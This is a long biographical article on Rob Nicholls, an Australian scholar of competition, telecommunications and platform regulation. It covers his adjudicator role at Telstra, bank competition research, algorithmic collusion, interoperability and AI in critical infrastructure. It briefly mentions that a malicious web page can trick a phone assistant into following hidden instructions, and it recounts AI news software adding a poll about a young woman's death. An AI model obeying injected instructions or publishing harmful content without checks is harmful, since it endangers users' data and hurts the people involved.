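# Rob Nicholls: career and work in Australian competition, telecommunications and technology regulation

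## Early career in telecommunications regulation and dispute resolution

Rob Nicholls is an Australian specialist in competition, telecommunications and technology regulation. He trained as an engineer and worked for law firms and the national competition regulator before becoming an academic, first at UNSW Sydney and later at the University of Sydney. From 2012 to 2020 he was the Independent Telecommunications Adjudicator, who dealt with disputes between Telstra, which owned Australia's national copper telephone network, and the rivals that rented it. He now writes and comments mainly on digital platforms, and in 2026 he proposed requiring them to be licensed or registered to operate in Australia.

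### Training and first posts

Nicholls earned his first degree, in electronics and communications engineering, at the University of Birmingham, and later an MA and a PhD at UNSW, according to LexisNexis' biography, *Dr Rob Nicholls*. He spent twelve years at the law firm Gilbert + Tobin as a client-facing consultant, and was a partner for part of that time. His work there was technical, as ARN reported in *Telstra nominates Independent Telecommunications Adjudicator*. In 2010 and 2011 he was a general manager in the communications arm of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), and by mid-2012 he was a consultant at another law firm, Webb Henderson, as iTnews reported in *First Telstra judge given nod*.

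UNSW's *Select Publications* includes a 2010 book chapter in which Nicholls applied cost-benefit analysis to the interception of communications in Australia. He also co-authored a commentary on radiocommunications law.

### Three regulators, and rules made before or after the event

The ACCC enforces competition and consumer law and regulates access to some networks, including Telstra's. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) covers a narrower field of telecommunications, broadcasting, radiocommunications and certain online content, according to the Australian Government's *ACMA Deputy Chair appointment*. The eSafety Commissioner regulates online safety and can order content removed and seek penalties from platforms. The commissioner is independent but relies on staff whom the ACMA must make available, according to ACMA and eSafety's *ACMA eSafety annual report 2024–25*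 (2025).

A regulator can act on a firm's conduct after the event (ex post enforcement) or set rules in advance (ex ante regulation). Ex post enforcement is action against a firm suspected of breaking a general law, such as the ban on misusing market power. The regulator has to learn of the conduct, collect evidence and persuade a court, and a small rival may have lost its customers by the time the court rules. Ex ante regulation specifies what a firm must or must not do, such as putting competitors' orders through the same process as its own. The regulator then has to prove only that the firm broke the rule, not that it harmed competition. But someone has to write the rule in detail and keep it current, and it may catch harmless conduct.

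Rules set in advance also need to be enforced. Before 2012 Telstra worked under a regime called operational separation, which was meant to make it treat its wholesale and retail customers equally. The ACCC could do little more than investigate and report to the minister, and it considered the regime largely ineffective, according to its compliance report for 2012–13, *Telstra’s Structural Separation Undertaking* (2014). A formal undertaking by Telstra replaced the regime. If Telstra breached the undertaking, the ACCC could ask the Federal Court for penalties and compensation. Any breach also violated Telstra's carrier licence conditions, with a possible fine of up to $10 million, according to the ACCC's report for 2016–17, *Telstra’s Structural Separation Undertaking* (2018).

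### A network owner that competes with its own customers

Telstra sold phone and broadband services to households and also rented its lines to competing providers, its "wholesale customers". A household that bought broadband from a competitor still depended on Telstra to connect and repair the line. If a repair was late, the household was likely to blame its provider and might well switch to Telstra, which would then collect a retail price instead of a wholesale charge. Telstra also learned a good deal about its competitors' business from the orders they had to send it.

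The ACCC called this an ability and an incentive to favour the retail arm. Its reports describe many instances of unequal treatment, much of it caused by computer systems and office routines. *Telstra's Structural Separation Undertaking* (2015), the ACCC's report for 2013–14, gives the clearest figures, which concern fault repairs. When a technician's visit was more than a day away, Telstra tested the line again. If the second test found nothing wrong, Telstra contacted its own retail customers and still sent the technician unless the customer confirmed that the service worked. For rivals' customers, Telstra closed the fault report if the rival did not respond in time. Between October 2013 and April 2014 it closed about 5,700 wholesale reports after such a test. Rivals reported more than 3,200 of them again within a week, and around 1,800, almost a third of the closed reports, proved to be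 faults on Telstra's network.

Information also leaked to Telstra's retail staff. Until April 2014, Telstra's main ordering system showed them a prominent "NON-TEL" flag on lines that carried a competitor's service. In 2012–13, Telstra reported an email that had encouraged a retail call-centre team to use rivals' protected information.

### Setting up the office

The government's long-term solution was to take the network business away from Telstra. Legislation introduced in late 2010 provided for customers to move from Telstra's lines to the National Broadband Network (NBN), a new wholesale-only network. The move would take years, so Telstra gave a structural separation undertaking to cover that period. The ACCC accepted it on 27 February 2012, and it took effect on 6 March (ACCC, *Telstra's structural separation undertaking*). In it, Telstra promised an adjudicator for disputes and "equivalence",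 meaning that it would supply its rivals and its own retail units to the same standard.

Telstra first suggested an adjudicator in 2009, according to iTnews' *Government distances Telstra from wholesale judge*. Its competitors doubted, with reason, that the adjudicator would be independent. According to the ACCC's *Establishment of the Independent Telecommunications Adjudicator* (2012), the office was a company whose only member was Telstra, and Telstra chose its directors. The company's chairman was Telstra's deputy chief financial officer. In response, the government changed the rules to require the ACCC's approval of any adjudicator, after consultation with wholesale customers.

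The ACCC had to approve the company's constitution, a Charter of Independence and Nicholls's appointment. Herbert Geer (2012), a law firm acting for the internet providers Adam Internet, iiNet, Internode and TransACT, found problems with five of the eighteen things the constitution had to do, including giving the adjudicator the power to resolve disputes. Telstra amended the draft, and the ACCC approved it on 3 May (ACCC, *ITA constitution approved*, 2012). The ACCC approved the charter on 22 May. On 20 June it approved Nicholls, after asking wholesale customers about him and other possible candidates (ACCC, *Role appointments*, 2012).

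The Office of the ITA's *Charter of Independence* set rules to limit Telstra's influence over the adjudicator it was paying for. The adjudicator could not discuss a live dispute with the company's directors unless the parties agreed. He could not work for Telstra or any other service provider during his term or for six months afterwards without the ACCC's consent. No bonus could depend on Telstra's performance or on what his decisions cost it. Only the company and the ACCC together could extend the two-year term, so Nicholls needed both to keep agreeing in order to serve eight years.

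The post was part-time, and Nicholls kept his consultancy at Webb Henderson but stopped working there on anything related to Australian telecommunications. He had also recently worked for the regulator that approved him, which might have worried Telstra more than its rivals. Wholesale customers supported the appointment, according to the ACCC's *Appointment of adjudicator gives Telstra wholesale customers new avenue for dispute resolution*. They had the most to lose from an adjudicator who favoured Telstra, so their support is stronger evidence of his independence than the wording of the charter.

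### What the adjudicator could decide

The adjudicator's powers are set out in Schedule 5 of the undertaking, in the text Telstra (2011) lodged with the Australian stock exchange. Telstra or a wholesale customer could bring a dispute if it had signed an agreement to take part and paid the fees. The dispute had to concern unequal treatment or the plan for moving customers to the NBN, and could not be about price. According to Telstra Wholesale's *Structural Separation Undertaking*, a complaint about unequal treatment normally went first to Telstra's own fast-track investigation, and to the adjudicator only if that failed. The party bringing the dispute could choose the ACCC as adjudicator instead.

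The adjudicator acted as an expert, not as an arbitrator. He could call for documents and performance data, question the staff who had handled an order, inspect telephone exchanges and appoint an independent engineer. The aim was to find and remove the root cause of a dispute, usually within five weeks.

His orders were to match the cause:

| What had gone wrong | What the adjudicator could direct |
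|---|---|
| A single lapse in a sound process | Telstra carries out the order by a set date |
| Staff repeatedly ignoring a sound process | Training or a compliance programme |
| A faulty system or process | Telstra proposes a redesign; if the proposal falls short, the adjudicator can prescribe the design |
| A failure by the wholesale customer | The customer trains its staff or proposes changes to its own systems |

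The adjudicator's powers were tightly limited. He could not impose a penalty, award compensation or make Telstra supply a new product. An order arising from one course of conduct could not cost a party more than $1 million unless he showed in writing that the change it required was necessary, effective, the cheapest solution and worth the money. No party had to spend more than $10 million in a calendar year complying with such orders.

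Within those limits, a decision was final and could not be appealed to a court unless it contained an obvious error or conflicted with the undertaking. The wholesale customer, but not Telstra, could also reject the decision within ten business days. This made the process fairly safe for a small provider to try, although it still had to pay to enter.

### A complaint, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an invented company called Harbour Broadband rents lines from Telstra. It orders ADSL, which is broadband over a telephone line, for a household that already has a working phone. Telstra's system rejects the order because the signal on the line is too weak. Four days later, Telstra's retail arm sells the same household an ADSL service.

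Harbour complains to Telstra, gets no satisfactory answer and takes the dispute to the adjudicator, who meets both sides and asks Telstra for its records of the two orders within five business days. By business day 15, he has found that the retail system looked for a second copper path to the house when the first was poor, but the wholesale system did not. He sends out a draft decision and meets the parties again by day 17 to see whether they will settle. They do not, so each files a response of no more than ten pages by day 20, and he issues his decision by day 22.

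He directs Telstra to propose a change so that both kinds of order use the same search. Telstra estimates the cost at $600,000, which is under the cap. If the estimate had been $1.4 million, he would have had to justify the expense in writing. Harbour gets a working ordering system but no compensation for the customer it lost.

A real complaint of January 2014, described in the ACCC's report for 2013–14, began in much the same way. Telstra found the same difference between its two systems and estimated that it had affected 282 customers of rival providers. The case ended with a "rectification proposal" that Telstra submitted to the ACCC for approval. Telstra offered compensation, which an adjudicator could not have ordered. It also removed the extra search from its retail system, so that both sides would get the same, worse answer. A duty of equal treatment does not by itself rule this out,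 and the ACCC accepted it as an effective remedy.

### The office in practice

It is unclear how many disputes Nicholls decided. Under the charter, he reported the number of complaints received, investigated and determined each year confidentially to the company's board and the ACCC. The undertaking also provided for the directors to publish a redacted copy. The ACCC's compliance reports show rivals' complaints being dealt with at other stages. In 2016–17, for instance, two went through Telstra's own fast-track process, and Telstra denied that either involved unequal treatment.

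One piece of expert advice that Nicholls gave as adjudicator is publicly documented in some detail. In the three quarters from April to December 2012, Telstra repaired basic telephone faults on time more often for its own customers than for its rivals' customers, with a gap of up to 5.79 percentage points for businesses. In December 2012 Telstra proposed a plan to fix this, and at the ACCC's request it engaged Nicholls to assess the plan. He concluded that the most likely cause was the priority Telstra had to give to customers with medical needs, and that the plan would probably not close the gap. Telstra submitted a revised plan in May 2014, and the ACCC accepted a further revision that October.

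The adjudicator's post was designed to be temporary. It fell vacant on 1 July 2020, the date set for completion of the NBN, when Telstra's interim duties of equal treatment lapsed. The ACCC took over the remaining disputes about moving customers to the NBN, with a fee of $8,000 and an expected wait of eight to twelve weeks. Nicholls had begun his academic career well before then, doing research at UNSW Law and lecturing part-time while still adjudicator, according to a biography from Technology and Society.

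## Research and public commentary in the UNSW years

Nicholls came to UNSW Business School after two research fellowships. At Swinburne University of Technology he worked on spectrum management, the allocation of radio frequencies to users such as broadcasters and mobile networks, according to *Rob Nicholls*, his profile at UNSW's Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation (CLMR). While there he also wrote an *ACMA Review Essay* on the communications regulator. By November 2014 he was a fellow of the Centre for International Finance and Regulation (CIFR), studying how competition law and financial regulation interact, according to CLMR's *Rob Nicholls on Competition Policy* (2014).

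### Competition between banks

The CIFR project examined which competition law and policy settings would work best for financial services. Two government inquiries, one into the financial system and one into competition policy, had prompted it. Nicholls led the research with Carolyn Evans, Deborah Healey, Marina Nehme and Charlotte Penel. The final report, which CIFR launched in August 2015, concentrated on retail banking, where four banks (Commonwealth Bank, Westpac, NAB and ANZ) hold most of the market. A long-standing "four pillars" policy stops them from merging with one another.

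Nicholls and Evans (2015), in *The Nature of Competition in Australian Retail Banking*, a working paper from the project, used the banking regulator's statistics to calculate each bank's share of lending from 2002 to 2014:

| | Loans to households | Loans to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Combined share of the four major banks | Rose from 70–75% to about 85% | Rose from about two-thirds to three-quarters |
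| Share of the largest other bank, 2014 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Banks with less than 1% each, 2014 | 23 | Almost 50 |

The number of lenders grew over the period, but the newcomers won very little business. HSBC, the insurer AMP and two smaller banks together had only about 2.5% of household lending, although HSBC and AMP were already well known. Nicholls and Evans thought it implausible that so many different firms were all bad at competing. They also rejected the idea that customers stayed with their banks because they were satisfied. The remaining explanations were the advantages of being an established bank and the trouble of switching.

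The report's main remedy for that trouble was account number portability, an idea taken from telecommunications. An Australian bank account has a six-digit code for the bank and branch, and an account number. A customer who changes banks gets new ones and has to redirect every salary payment and direct debit. Under portability, the customer would keep the number, as mobile customers do when they change networks, and a central database would show which bank held the account. A second database would hold the customer's standing payment instructions. The team cited British research in which 35% of consumers and 40% of businesses said they would be more likely to switch if they could keep their account details, according to the extracts in barnoldlaw (2015), *CIFR report on Competition In Financial Services*.

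The main objection to portability was its cost. Kavanagh (2015) reported in *Account number portability back on the agenda* that Bernie Fraser, a former Reserve Bank governor, had already studied portability for the government and concluded that it would cost more than it was worth, and that the banks called it unnecessary. Nicholls said the measures would not be expensive, according to Goh (2015) in *Removal of four pillar policy needed*. His team suggested merging the two existing numbers into one instead of creating a new system, and letting one of the four big banks run the database while the other three checked it. They pointed out that Telstra ran the equivalent database of phone numbers. This would have saved money, but it would also have put a dominant bank in charge of a system its smaller rivals depended on. Nicholls was then the adjudicator for disputes arising from this kind of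 arrangement at Telstra.

Nicholls also told Goh that customers who compare banks and find little difference will stay where they are. If so, portability would help only where a smaller bank offered something better. The report's other proposal on switching was to give customers access to the data their bank holds on them so that third parties could compare offers. This would at least show customers whether a smaller bank had a better offer. The government later took up the proposal, and in 2018 Nicholls and his UNSW colleague Katharine Kemp made a submission on its draft Consumer Data Right bill.

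The team's most contentious recommendation was to abolish the four pillars policy. The team argued that the policy gave the four banks an implicit government guarantee and discouraged new entrants, and that ordinary merger law was enough to prevent harmful mergers. But merger law had not stopped Westpac from buying St George, a large regional bank. That purchase, which the ACCC chose not to oppose, did more than anything else to concentrate household lending.

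Paul Fletcher, then parliamentary secretary to the communications minister, spoke at the launch. He supported portability, drawing on his time as an executive at the phone company Optus, where many of the sales staff had been "dead against" the mobile version. But Fletcher (2015), in *Centre For International Finance And Regulation report launch*, rejected the proposal on the four pillars. He also warned that the collapse of a major bank, unlike that of a phone company, would threaten the whole economy.

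Nicholls and Evans had questioned whether concentration made banking safe. They cited the International Monetary Fund's warning that the four banks were so alike that trouble in one could spread quickly to the others, and they doubted that any of the smaller banks could take over a failed major bank's business. Both points are good reasons to want larger small banks, but not to let the big four merge. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, later supported the recommendation, calling the policy "redundant" in 2018 and saying existing laws were strong enough, according to MinterEllison's *Final PC Report into competition in the Australian Financial System released*.

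### Posts at UNSW and UTS

Nicholls joined UNSW Business School in September 2015, according to ANZSOG's *Rob Nicholls*. He began as a lecturer in business law, teaching law and ethics to business students, and later became an associate professor of regulation and governance. He directed the school's Regulatory Laboratory. In 2023, the laboratory and the Allens Hub, another UNSW centre, made a joint submission to the federal government on responsible AI. Nicholls was also a deputy director of the UNSW Institute for Cybersecurity and a visiting professional fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), according to IIC's *Rob Nicholls (Dr)*.

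His publications cover an unusually wide range of subjects. UNSW Allens Hub's *Associate Professor Rob Nicholls* lists work on franchise insolvency, illegal fishing and the handling of complaints at universities. He also kept writing about networked industries, publishing an article on spectrum auctions with the economist Martin Cave in 2017 and one on electricity regulation in 2018. From about 2017 he wrote a good deal about digital platforms and pricing software.

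### When software sets the price

Online sellers increasingly let software set their prices, and this can keep prices high without anyone planning it. Suppose two shops each pay $60 for the same headphones, charge $100 and sell 50 pairs a week, for a profit of $2,000. One cuts its price to $90, and the other's software matches it within minutes. Each shop still sells about 50 pairs but now makes only $1,500. Software that learns from such results will stop cutting prices. Customers then pay more than they would if the shops competed, although the shops have never agreed on anything.

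This is known as algorithmic tacit collusion, one of the problems Nicholls (2017) examined in *Mind the gap*. Courts usually look for a meeting of minds between the firms and a commitment to fix the price, and he argued that it was not clear that bots met either test. He found price fixing unethical from several standpoints, but was less sure that this form of it was illegal.

A bill then before the Australian parliament would ban any "concerted practice" (cooperation that falls short of an agreement) that substantially lessened competition. According to a summary of his paper by SMU, a university in Singapore, Nicholls thought the ban might make Australia one of the first countries able to deal with algorithmic collusion under competition law, though more by accident than design. He also warned of unintended consequences.

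After Parliament passed the ban, Nicholls wrote about it again in 2018 with the competition lawyer Brent Fisse. In a submission to the New Zealand government, they were doubtful about using the same test there. They accepted a case for prohibiting algorithmic coordination, but only if lawmakers could draft a workable prohibition, and they called the idea of a concerted practice "nebulous". A vague ban could also catch a shop that watches its rival's prices and responds to them, which is usually just competition.

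Xiong and Crowe, in *Revisiting the Notion of Agreement in Australian Cartel Law*, are more confident in the existing law. They argue that "parallel" algorithms, which firms use to move their prices together, already amount to an agreement, though this may be hard to prove. They also argue that "signalling" algorithms, which announce a price change for rivals to follow, are a concerted practice. The headphone shops remain a hard case, since nobody instructed their software to coordinate and it sends no signals. Monash University's *Algorithmic collusion and competition law* describes a way to study such cases, in which a regulator would run its own software alongside an industry's algorithms until that software copied their responses, then change the conditions to see what made collusion more likely.

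In *Regtech as an antitrust enforcement tool*, Nicholls (2020) explored how the regulator could use "regtech", or regulatory technology, to catch firms that broke the rules. Financial firms already used it, mainly to help them comply. His test case was resale price maintenance (a supplier stopping retailers from selling below a set price) on shopping sites such as eBay, AliExpress and Amazon Marketplace.

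The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Antitrust Regulator* warns that AI tools for regulators generally need a mathematically precise goal and plenty of current data, which firms are often reluctant to share. Prices on a shopping site are public, so a regulator can collect them without the seller's help. The goal is harder to define. Ten retailers may all charge $199 because the supplier insists on it, or because none of them can afford to charge less. Software can detect the matching prices, but an investigator still has to find evidence of the supplier's instruction.

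### Writing for general readers

Nicholls also wrote regularly for the public, mostly in The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. He covered bank switching, air fares, voice assistants and the government's efforts to make Google and Facebook pay for news. In 2019 he and Kemp called the government's response to the ACCC's inquiry into digital platforms "a let down". His subjects in 2023 included tax fraud, workplace secrets and AI-written news.

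The fraud exploited myGov, the portal Australians use to deal with government agencies online. Criminals used stolen identity documents to open a myGov account in someone else's name. With a few more details, such as a payslip and a bank account number, they could link it to the victim's tax records. They then replaced the victim's bank details with their own and collected the refund. In *How the $500 million ATO fraud highlights myGov identity flaws*, Nicholls wrote that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had paid out more than half a billion dollars in this way between July 2021 and February 2023. The ATO's own figures covered false claims filed, whether or not they were paid. These totalled $557 million over two financial years and affected more than 15,000 people, according to iTnews' *ATO attackers filed $557 million in false claims*.

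Nicholls's main advice to the ATO was to confirm any change of bank details on a tax account with the taxpayer through another channel, and perhaps with the employer as well, before paying. He said it should also look for bank accounts linked to more than one myGov account. He told readers to make sure the ATO held only their own bank details, and to give their tax file number only to the few bodies that need it.

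Later investigations supported him on the central point. *TaxID Fraud Summary slidedeck* (2024), from the federal tax watchdog, the IGTO, includes a case in which the ATO neither prevented an unauthorised change of bank details nor told the taxpayer about it. In another, the ATO paid a fraudster a $46,000 refund without checking the claimed tax credits against the employer's reports. The watchdog called for changes to make refunds harder to divert. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Keeping myGov secure* (August 2024) examined how Services Australia, which is responsible for myGov, had responded to this kind of fraud.

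Nicholls warned employees about giving away work secrets on ChatGPT. The risk is legal as well as technical. According to the law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Behind code doors*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is unlikely to be obliged to keep secrets typed into the ordinary version confidential. OpenAI has since introduced ChatGPT Enterprise, which encrypts business customers' data and does not use it to train the model. HWL Ebsworth thinks a duty of confidence is much more likely to apply there. The warning still applies to staff who use a personal account at work.

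In *Do you trust AI to write the news?*, Nicholls (2023) discussed a poll that Microsoft's software had added to a republished Guardian story about the death of Lilie James, a young sports coach in Sydney. The poll asked readers to guess how she died. Nicholls blamed a lack of human involvement. He thought Microsoft had probably relied on the AI model's built-in safeguards and given too little thought to the harm the model could do on a news page. He contrasted this with News Corp, where a team of four used AI to produce about 3,000 articles a week and checked that they made sense. He recommended using AI to help journalists, for instance to sort through large amounts of material, but not to replace them.

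He also wrote that AI could not match the quality of a journalist's work, but he was judging models that are now several generations old. His concern about checking has held up better, as newsrooms are still struggling with bias, verification and invented facts, according to UTS's *Gen AI and Journalism*. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, has since announced a trial of AI in its journalism, according to the University of Sydney's *ABC will trial using AI for journalism*.

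Nicholls was still at UNSW when the Law Association of New Zealand republished his article on 10 November 2023. By September 2024 he was at the University of Sydney.

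## Work on AI, news and competition at the University of Sydney

Nicholls is a senior research associate at the University of Sydney. In 2024 the university listed him under its Discipline of Media and Communications, where he was also an "expert industry consultant". He later moved to its Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, a group of more than 60 researchers from across the university. Terry Flew, a professor of digital communication, and Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor of law, direct the centre.

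Google, IBM and Andrew Forrest's investment company, Tatterang, help to fund the centre, according to the University of Sydney. Forrest, a mining magnate, has sued in the United States over deepfakes that showed him promoting crypto scams. The university says it has strict rules on conflicts of interest. Nicholls advises regulators, governments and regulated companies, and has appeared as an expert witness in the Federal Court, according to a speaker biography from the Law Society of New South Wales (2025). There is little sign that Google's funding has softened his views, since much of what he has proposed at Sydney would take money or control away from the company.

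### A report card on social media

In September 2024, a parliamentary committee was studying social media, and the government had recently proposed a minimum age for using it. In *How well is the Australian government regulating social media?*, Nicholls (2024) judged the results so far to be mixed. He asked whether the platforms were helping to regulate themselves and whether they met their obligations to society.

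Most platforms set their own minimum age at 13. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, thought parents should manage their children's accounts. Nicholls pointed out that this left other people to enforce a rule Meta had written. Meta generally responded to takedown notices, partly because it had a team in Australia to handle them, but X, formerly Twitter, had little presence in the country. "Regulatory enforcement requires someone to be regulated," Nicholls wrote, and he later made this point central to his proposal for platform licensing.

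He also thought the News Media Bargaining Code was becoming less effective. Under the code, a minister can designate a platform that has more bargaining power than news publishers and does too little to support Australian news. The platform must then negotiate with publishers, and an arbitrator can set the payment if they can't agree. For three years, the threat of designation was enough to produce deals. But Meta had since blocked news in Canada rather than pay for it, without much damage to itself, so it could now credibly threaten to do the same in Australia.

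One replacement would be a tax on digital services, but Nicholls warned of trouble if it appeared to single out particular foreign companies. The university had suggested a levy on all providers of digital content services. A broad levy is easier to reconcile with Australia's tax and trade commitments, though it could also apply to companies that have taken nothing from the news industry.

His other concern was coordination among the regulators that have some responsibility for platforms: the ACCC, the ACMA, the eSafety Commissioner and the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. A scam advertisement on Facebook can concern several of them at once. They meet as the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which Nicholls called "important, but unfunded". He thought the forum could track the money as well as the content, and that its members would coordinate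 much more easily with a budget.

A Senate committee found a gap when it asked the forum's four regulators which of them protects people who pay for subscriptions they do not use. They could not name an agency, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The way forward*. In June 2025 the ACCC recommended funding the forum for five years, Mi3 reported. Funding would help with problems that several regulators share, but not with one that none of them is responsible for, which needs a change in the law.

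### Asking AI companies to pay for news

The government then proposed the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by making deals with publishers. A platform that blocked news, as Meta did in Canada, would still be liable for the charge.

In December 2025 Nicholls, Flew and three colleagues responded to the Treasury's consultation on the plan. They asked the Treasury to consider including major generative AI platforms as well as search and social media services, according to the University of Sydney's *Research Publications and Outputs*. A search engine that shows a headline may send the reader to the publisher's site, but a chatbot can summarise the story so well that the reader never visits, and the publisher earns nothing from advertising or subscriptions. If the charge covered only search and social media, it could also favour companies that answer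 questions through chatbots over those that use search engines.

It is hard to decide which AI companies to include. Many people use a chatbot mainly to write emails or computer code, so a charge on all of its revenue would bear little relation to its use of news. But the same is true of Facebook, where news is a small part of what people read. The incentive makes more sense as a way to fund journalism than as a price for particular articles.

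The group also wanted the Treasury to count gross Australian revenue across the whole company, including goods and services tax (GST). With a threshold of $250 million a year, for example, a company might earn $150 million from advertising through one subsidiary and $90 million from subscriptions through another. Neither subsidiary reaches the threshold alone, but together they earn $240 million, or $264 million with 10% GST, so the company would have to take part. Adding up the subsidiaries' revenue closes a loophole. Including GST is harder to justify, because the company passes that money on to the government.

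Smaller publishers could still miss out, since a platform can reduce its charge by dealing with a few large ones. The submission therefore suggested letting small publishers bargain collectively. It also called for stronger reporting on how much publishers receive and how they spend it, without which nobody outside the companies could tell whether the money had paid for journalists or dividends.

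### Making rival services connect

Interoperability, the ability of rival services to connect and exchange data, is meant to weaken a dominant platform's position, whereas a levy only takes some of its revenue. *Ex Ante Interoperability Regulation for Competitive Digital Markets* (Brown, Marsden and Nicholls, 2025) traces the development of interoperability as a remedy since the 1990s and compares the approaches of the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia. Nicholls's co-authors, Ian Brown and Chris Marsden, specialise in internet regulation.

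Marsden and Nicholls had explained the economics in SCL's *Interoperability* (2019). They used Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. By this rule, a messaging service with 9 million users and a rival with 1 million have values of 81 and 1, or 82 in total. If they connect, their combined network of 10 million users has a value of 100.

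Everyone gains, but the small service and its customers gain most. Its customers can now reach 10 million people instead of 1 million, while the large service's customers can reach 10 million instead of 9 million. Customers of the large service also no longer have to stay there to keep in touch with friends, so the small service can win customers with better privacy or a lower price. A dominant company may therefore refuse to connect even when connecting would make the whole network more valuable.

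The 2019 article included a draft rule on dominant platforms' application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which one company's software uses another's. A platform could publish standard terms on which any qualified rival could connect. Otherwise, it would have to provide access on request, at the technical quality it gave itself, and fix faults as quickly as it fixed its own. Nicholls was then still the adjudicator for disputes over much the same duty at Telstra.

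Marsden and Nicholls also saw access to APIs as a way to supervise AI. Publishing an algorithm does not help much if the algorithm and its training data keep changing, and rerunning an old version shows only how it used to behave. With API access, a regulator could test the live system, for example by sending a lender's software pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the answers. Such tests can reveal discrimination without explaining its cause.

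The same article called attempts to impose a duty of care on platforms "highly inappropriate". Nicholls has since changed his mind and supports one.

The three jurisdictions approach regulation differently. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets out the duties in the legislation itself. A designated messaging service must connect its basic functions with a rival's on request and free of charge, according to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*. The UK's competition regulator designates powerful companies and then writes requirements for each of them. Australia has only proposed upfront rules to stop large platforms from shutting out competitors, and the Australian Treasury (2024) consulted on the proposal.

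Nicholls attended a closed workshop on the proposal at the end of 2024. In a 2026 interview on the legal podcast *Ruminants*, he said the questions there had given him the impression that drafting was only weeks away. No draft had appeared by then, and he said he did not know why. He thought the delay encouraged platforms to test the limits of the general law and gave them time to strengthen their hold on the market.

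Brown, Marsden and Nicholls ended their 2025 article by discussing AI, which they counted among the largest emerging digital platforms. Europe has since applied its rules to AI, and in January 2026 the European Commission started proceedings on how Google must open its Android phone software to rival AI systems. It issued its decision in July, and Google must comply by 2027, according to Wolters Kluwer.

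The most serious objection to such access is security. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argues in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) that the Commission is demanding deep access to phones for AI systems that are "inherently unpredictable". An assistant that can read messages and operate other apps can do a lot of damage if a malicious web page tricks it into following hidden instructions. But Google's own assistant carries the same kind of risk, so the danger is a good reason to make every assistant with this access pass the same security tests and a weak reason to limit the access to Google's.

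In 2019 Marsden and Nicholls had accepted part of the objection. They warned that badly designed connections could expose personal data, and that common standards could hold back new products. They proposed applying the duty only to dominant companies, partly so that a service such as Signal, which is built around privacy, could refuse to connect with a less secure one.

The other objection, made by ICLE, a law and economics research centre, is that the DMA has removed useful features and made smaller businesses such as hotels harder to find online. Supporters cite forecasts of large gains. According to CSIS's *Australia's Digital Market Regulation*, the EU estimated that reforms of this kind could add between €43 billion and €174 billion to its GDP, and the UK expected a net benefit of about £5.2 billion over ten years from its own law. These figures cover whole packages of rules, so they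 are weak evidence for the effect of interoperability alone, and the EU's highest estimate is about four times its lowest.

Marsden and Nicholls proposed letting the platform charge for access at a price that covered its costs and returned a normal profit. This is fairer to the platform than the EU's free access for messaging services. It also requires the regulator to work out what access costs, which has often caused long disputes in telecommunications.

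### AI and the law on critical infrastructure

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers eleven sectors, including energy, banking and communications. Operators must register covered assets and keep a plan for managing risks, including those from suppliers. They must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72. Nicholls (2026) argued in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* that AI services and content delivery networks had become essential but did not clearly fall under the Act.

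A content delivery network keeps copies of websites on servers close to their users, and often filters out attacks. If it fails, people may be unable to reach a bank's website even though the bank's own computers are working. Five American companies dominate the market. Nicholls thought some of them, such as Akamai, Cloudflare and Fastly, probably fell outside the Act because they were neither telecommunications carriers nor data centres of the kind it defines.

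His main example was the Akamai outage of 17 June 2021. A service that protects customers from floods of hostile traffic failed when a value in its routing table, which directs internet traffic, exceeded its limit. The disruption lasted about four hours and affected about 500 customers worldwide. They included three of Australia's four major banks (Commonwealth Bank, ANZ and Westpac), Virgin Australia and Australia Post. The Reserve Bank had to cancel operations in the interbank market.

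The example shows that many institutions can depend on one supplier, but the fault was in Akamai's protection service rather than its content delivery network, so a law written only for delivery networks might not cover it. An outage at Fastly earlier that month fits his argument better. It also disrupted some customers of other networks, because those networks sent traffic through Fastly.

Banks already have to plan for failures by their suppliers. The best argument for regulating the suppliers too is that a bank can arrange its own backup but cannot easily see whether its competitors rely on the same company. A regulator with a register of suppliers could see which banks share a supplier.

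Nicholls made a similar case about AI. Commonwealth Bank was working with OpenAI on fraud detection, and Bendigo Bank was introducing Google's Gemini, but the major providers ran their models mainly in the United States. In December 2024 a power failure at a Microsoft data centre took ChatGPT offline for about nine hours. He argued that a business could not quickly switch providers, because models differ in abilities and safety and each has to be fitted into the business's own systems.

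He criticised Australia for relying on voluntary AI ethics principles and "hoping existing laws will suffice". The EU, by contrast, classes AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk and requires risk management and human oversight. Nicholls recommended naming AI services and content delivery networks in the Australian Act. He also wanted rules on keeping AI services running, on control over Australian data, and on human oversight where AI is used in critical decisions.

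Naming AI services in the Act would settle whether it applies to them, but not which ones it covers. A failed fraud detection system can hold up thousands of payments, while a failed office chatbot is usually a nuisance. Nicholls also complained that the Act's precise definitions had missed services that did not exist when Parliament wrote them. A new list would eventually have the same problem, so it would need updating.

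In a related submission, Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, wanted the Act to address the risks of facilities that train and run general-purpose AI models, and to prepare for AI systems becoming critical infrastructure themselves. Nicholls was more concerned with outages and foreign control of services that Australians already use.

Jill Slay, the independent reviewer, reported to the government on 2 February 2026. She singled out AI services, large cloud providers and content delivery networks, according to StreamingMeme's *Australia Eyes CDNs, Cloud for Critical Infrastructure Law Overhaul* (2026). This matches Nicholls's argument, which others also made. By July the Department of Home Affairs was consulting on changes to the Act, according to the software industry group BSA (2026).

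### Misinformation and data centres

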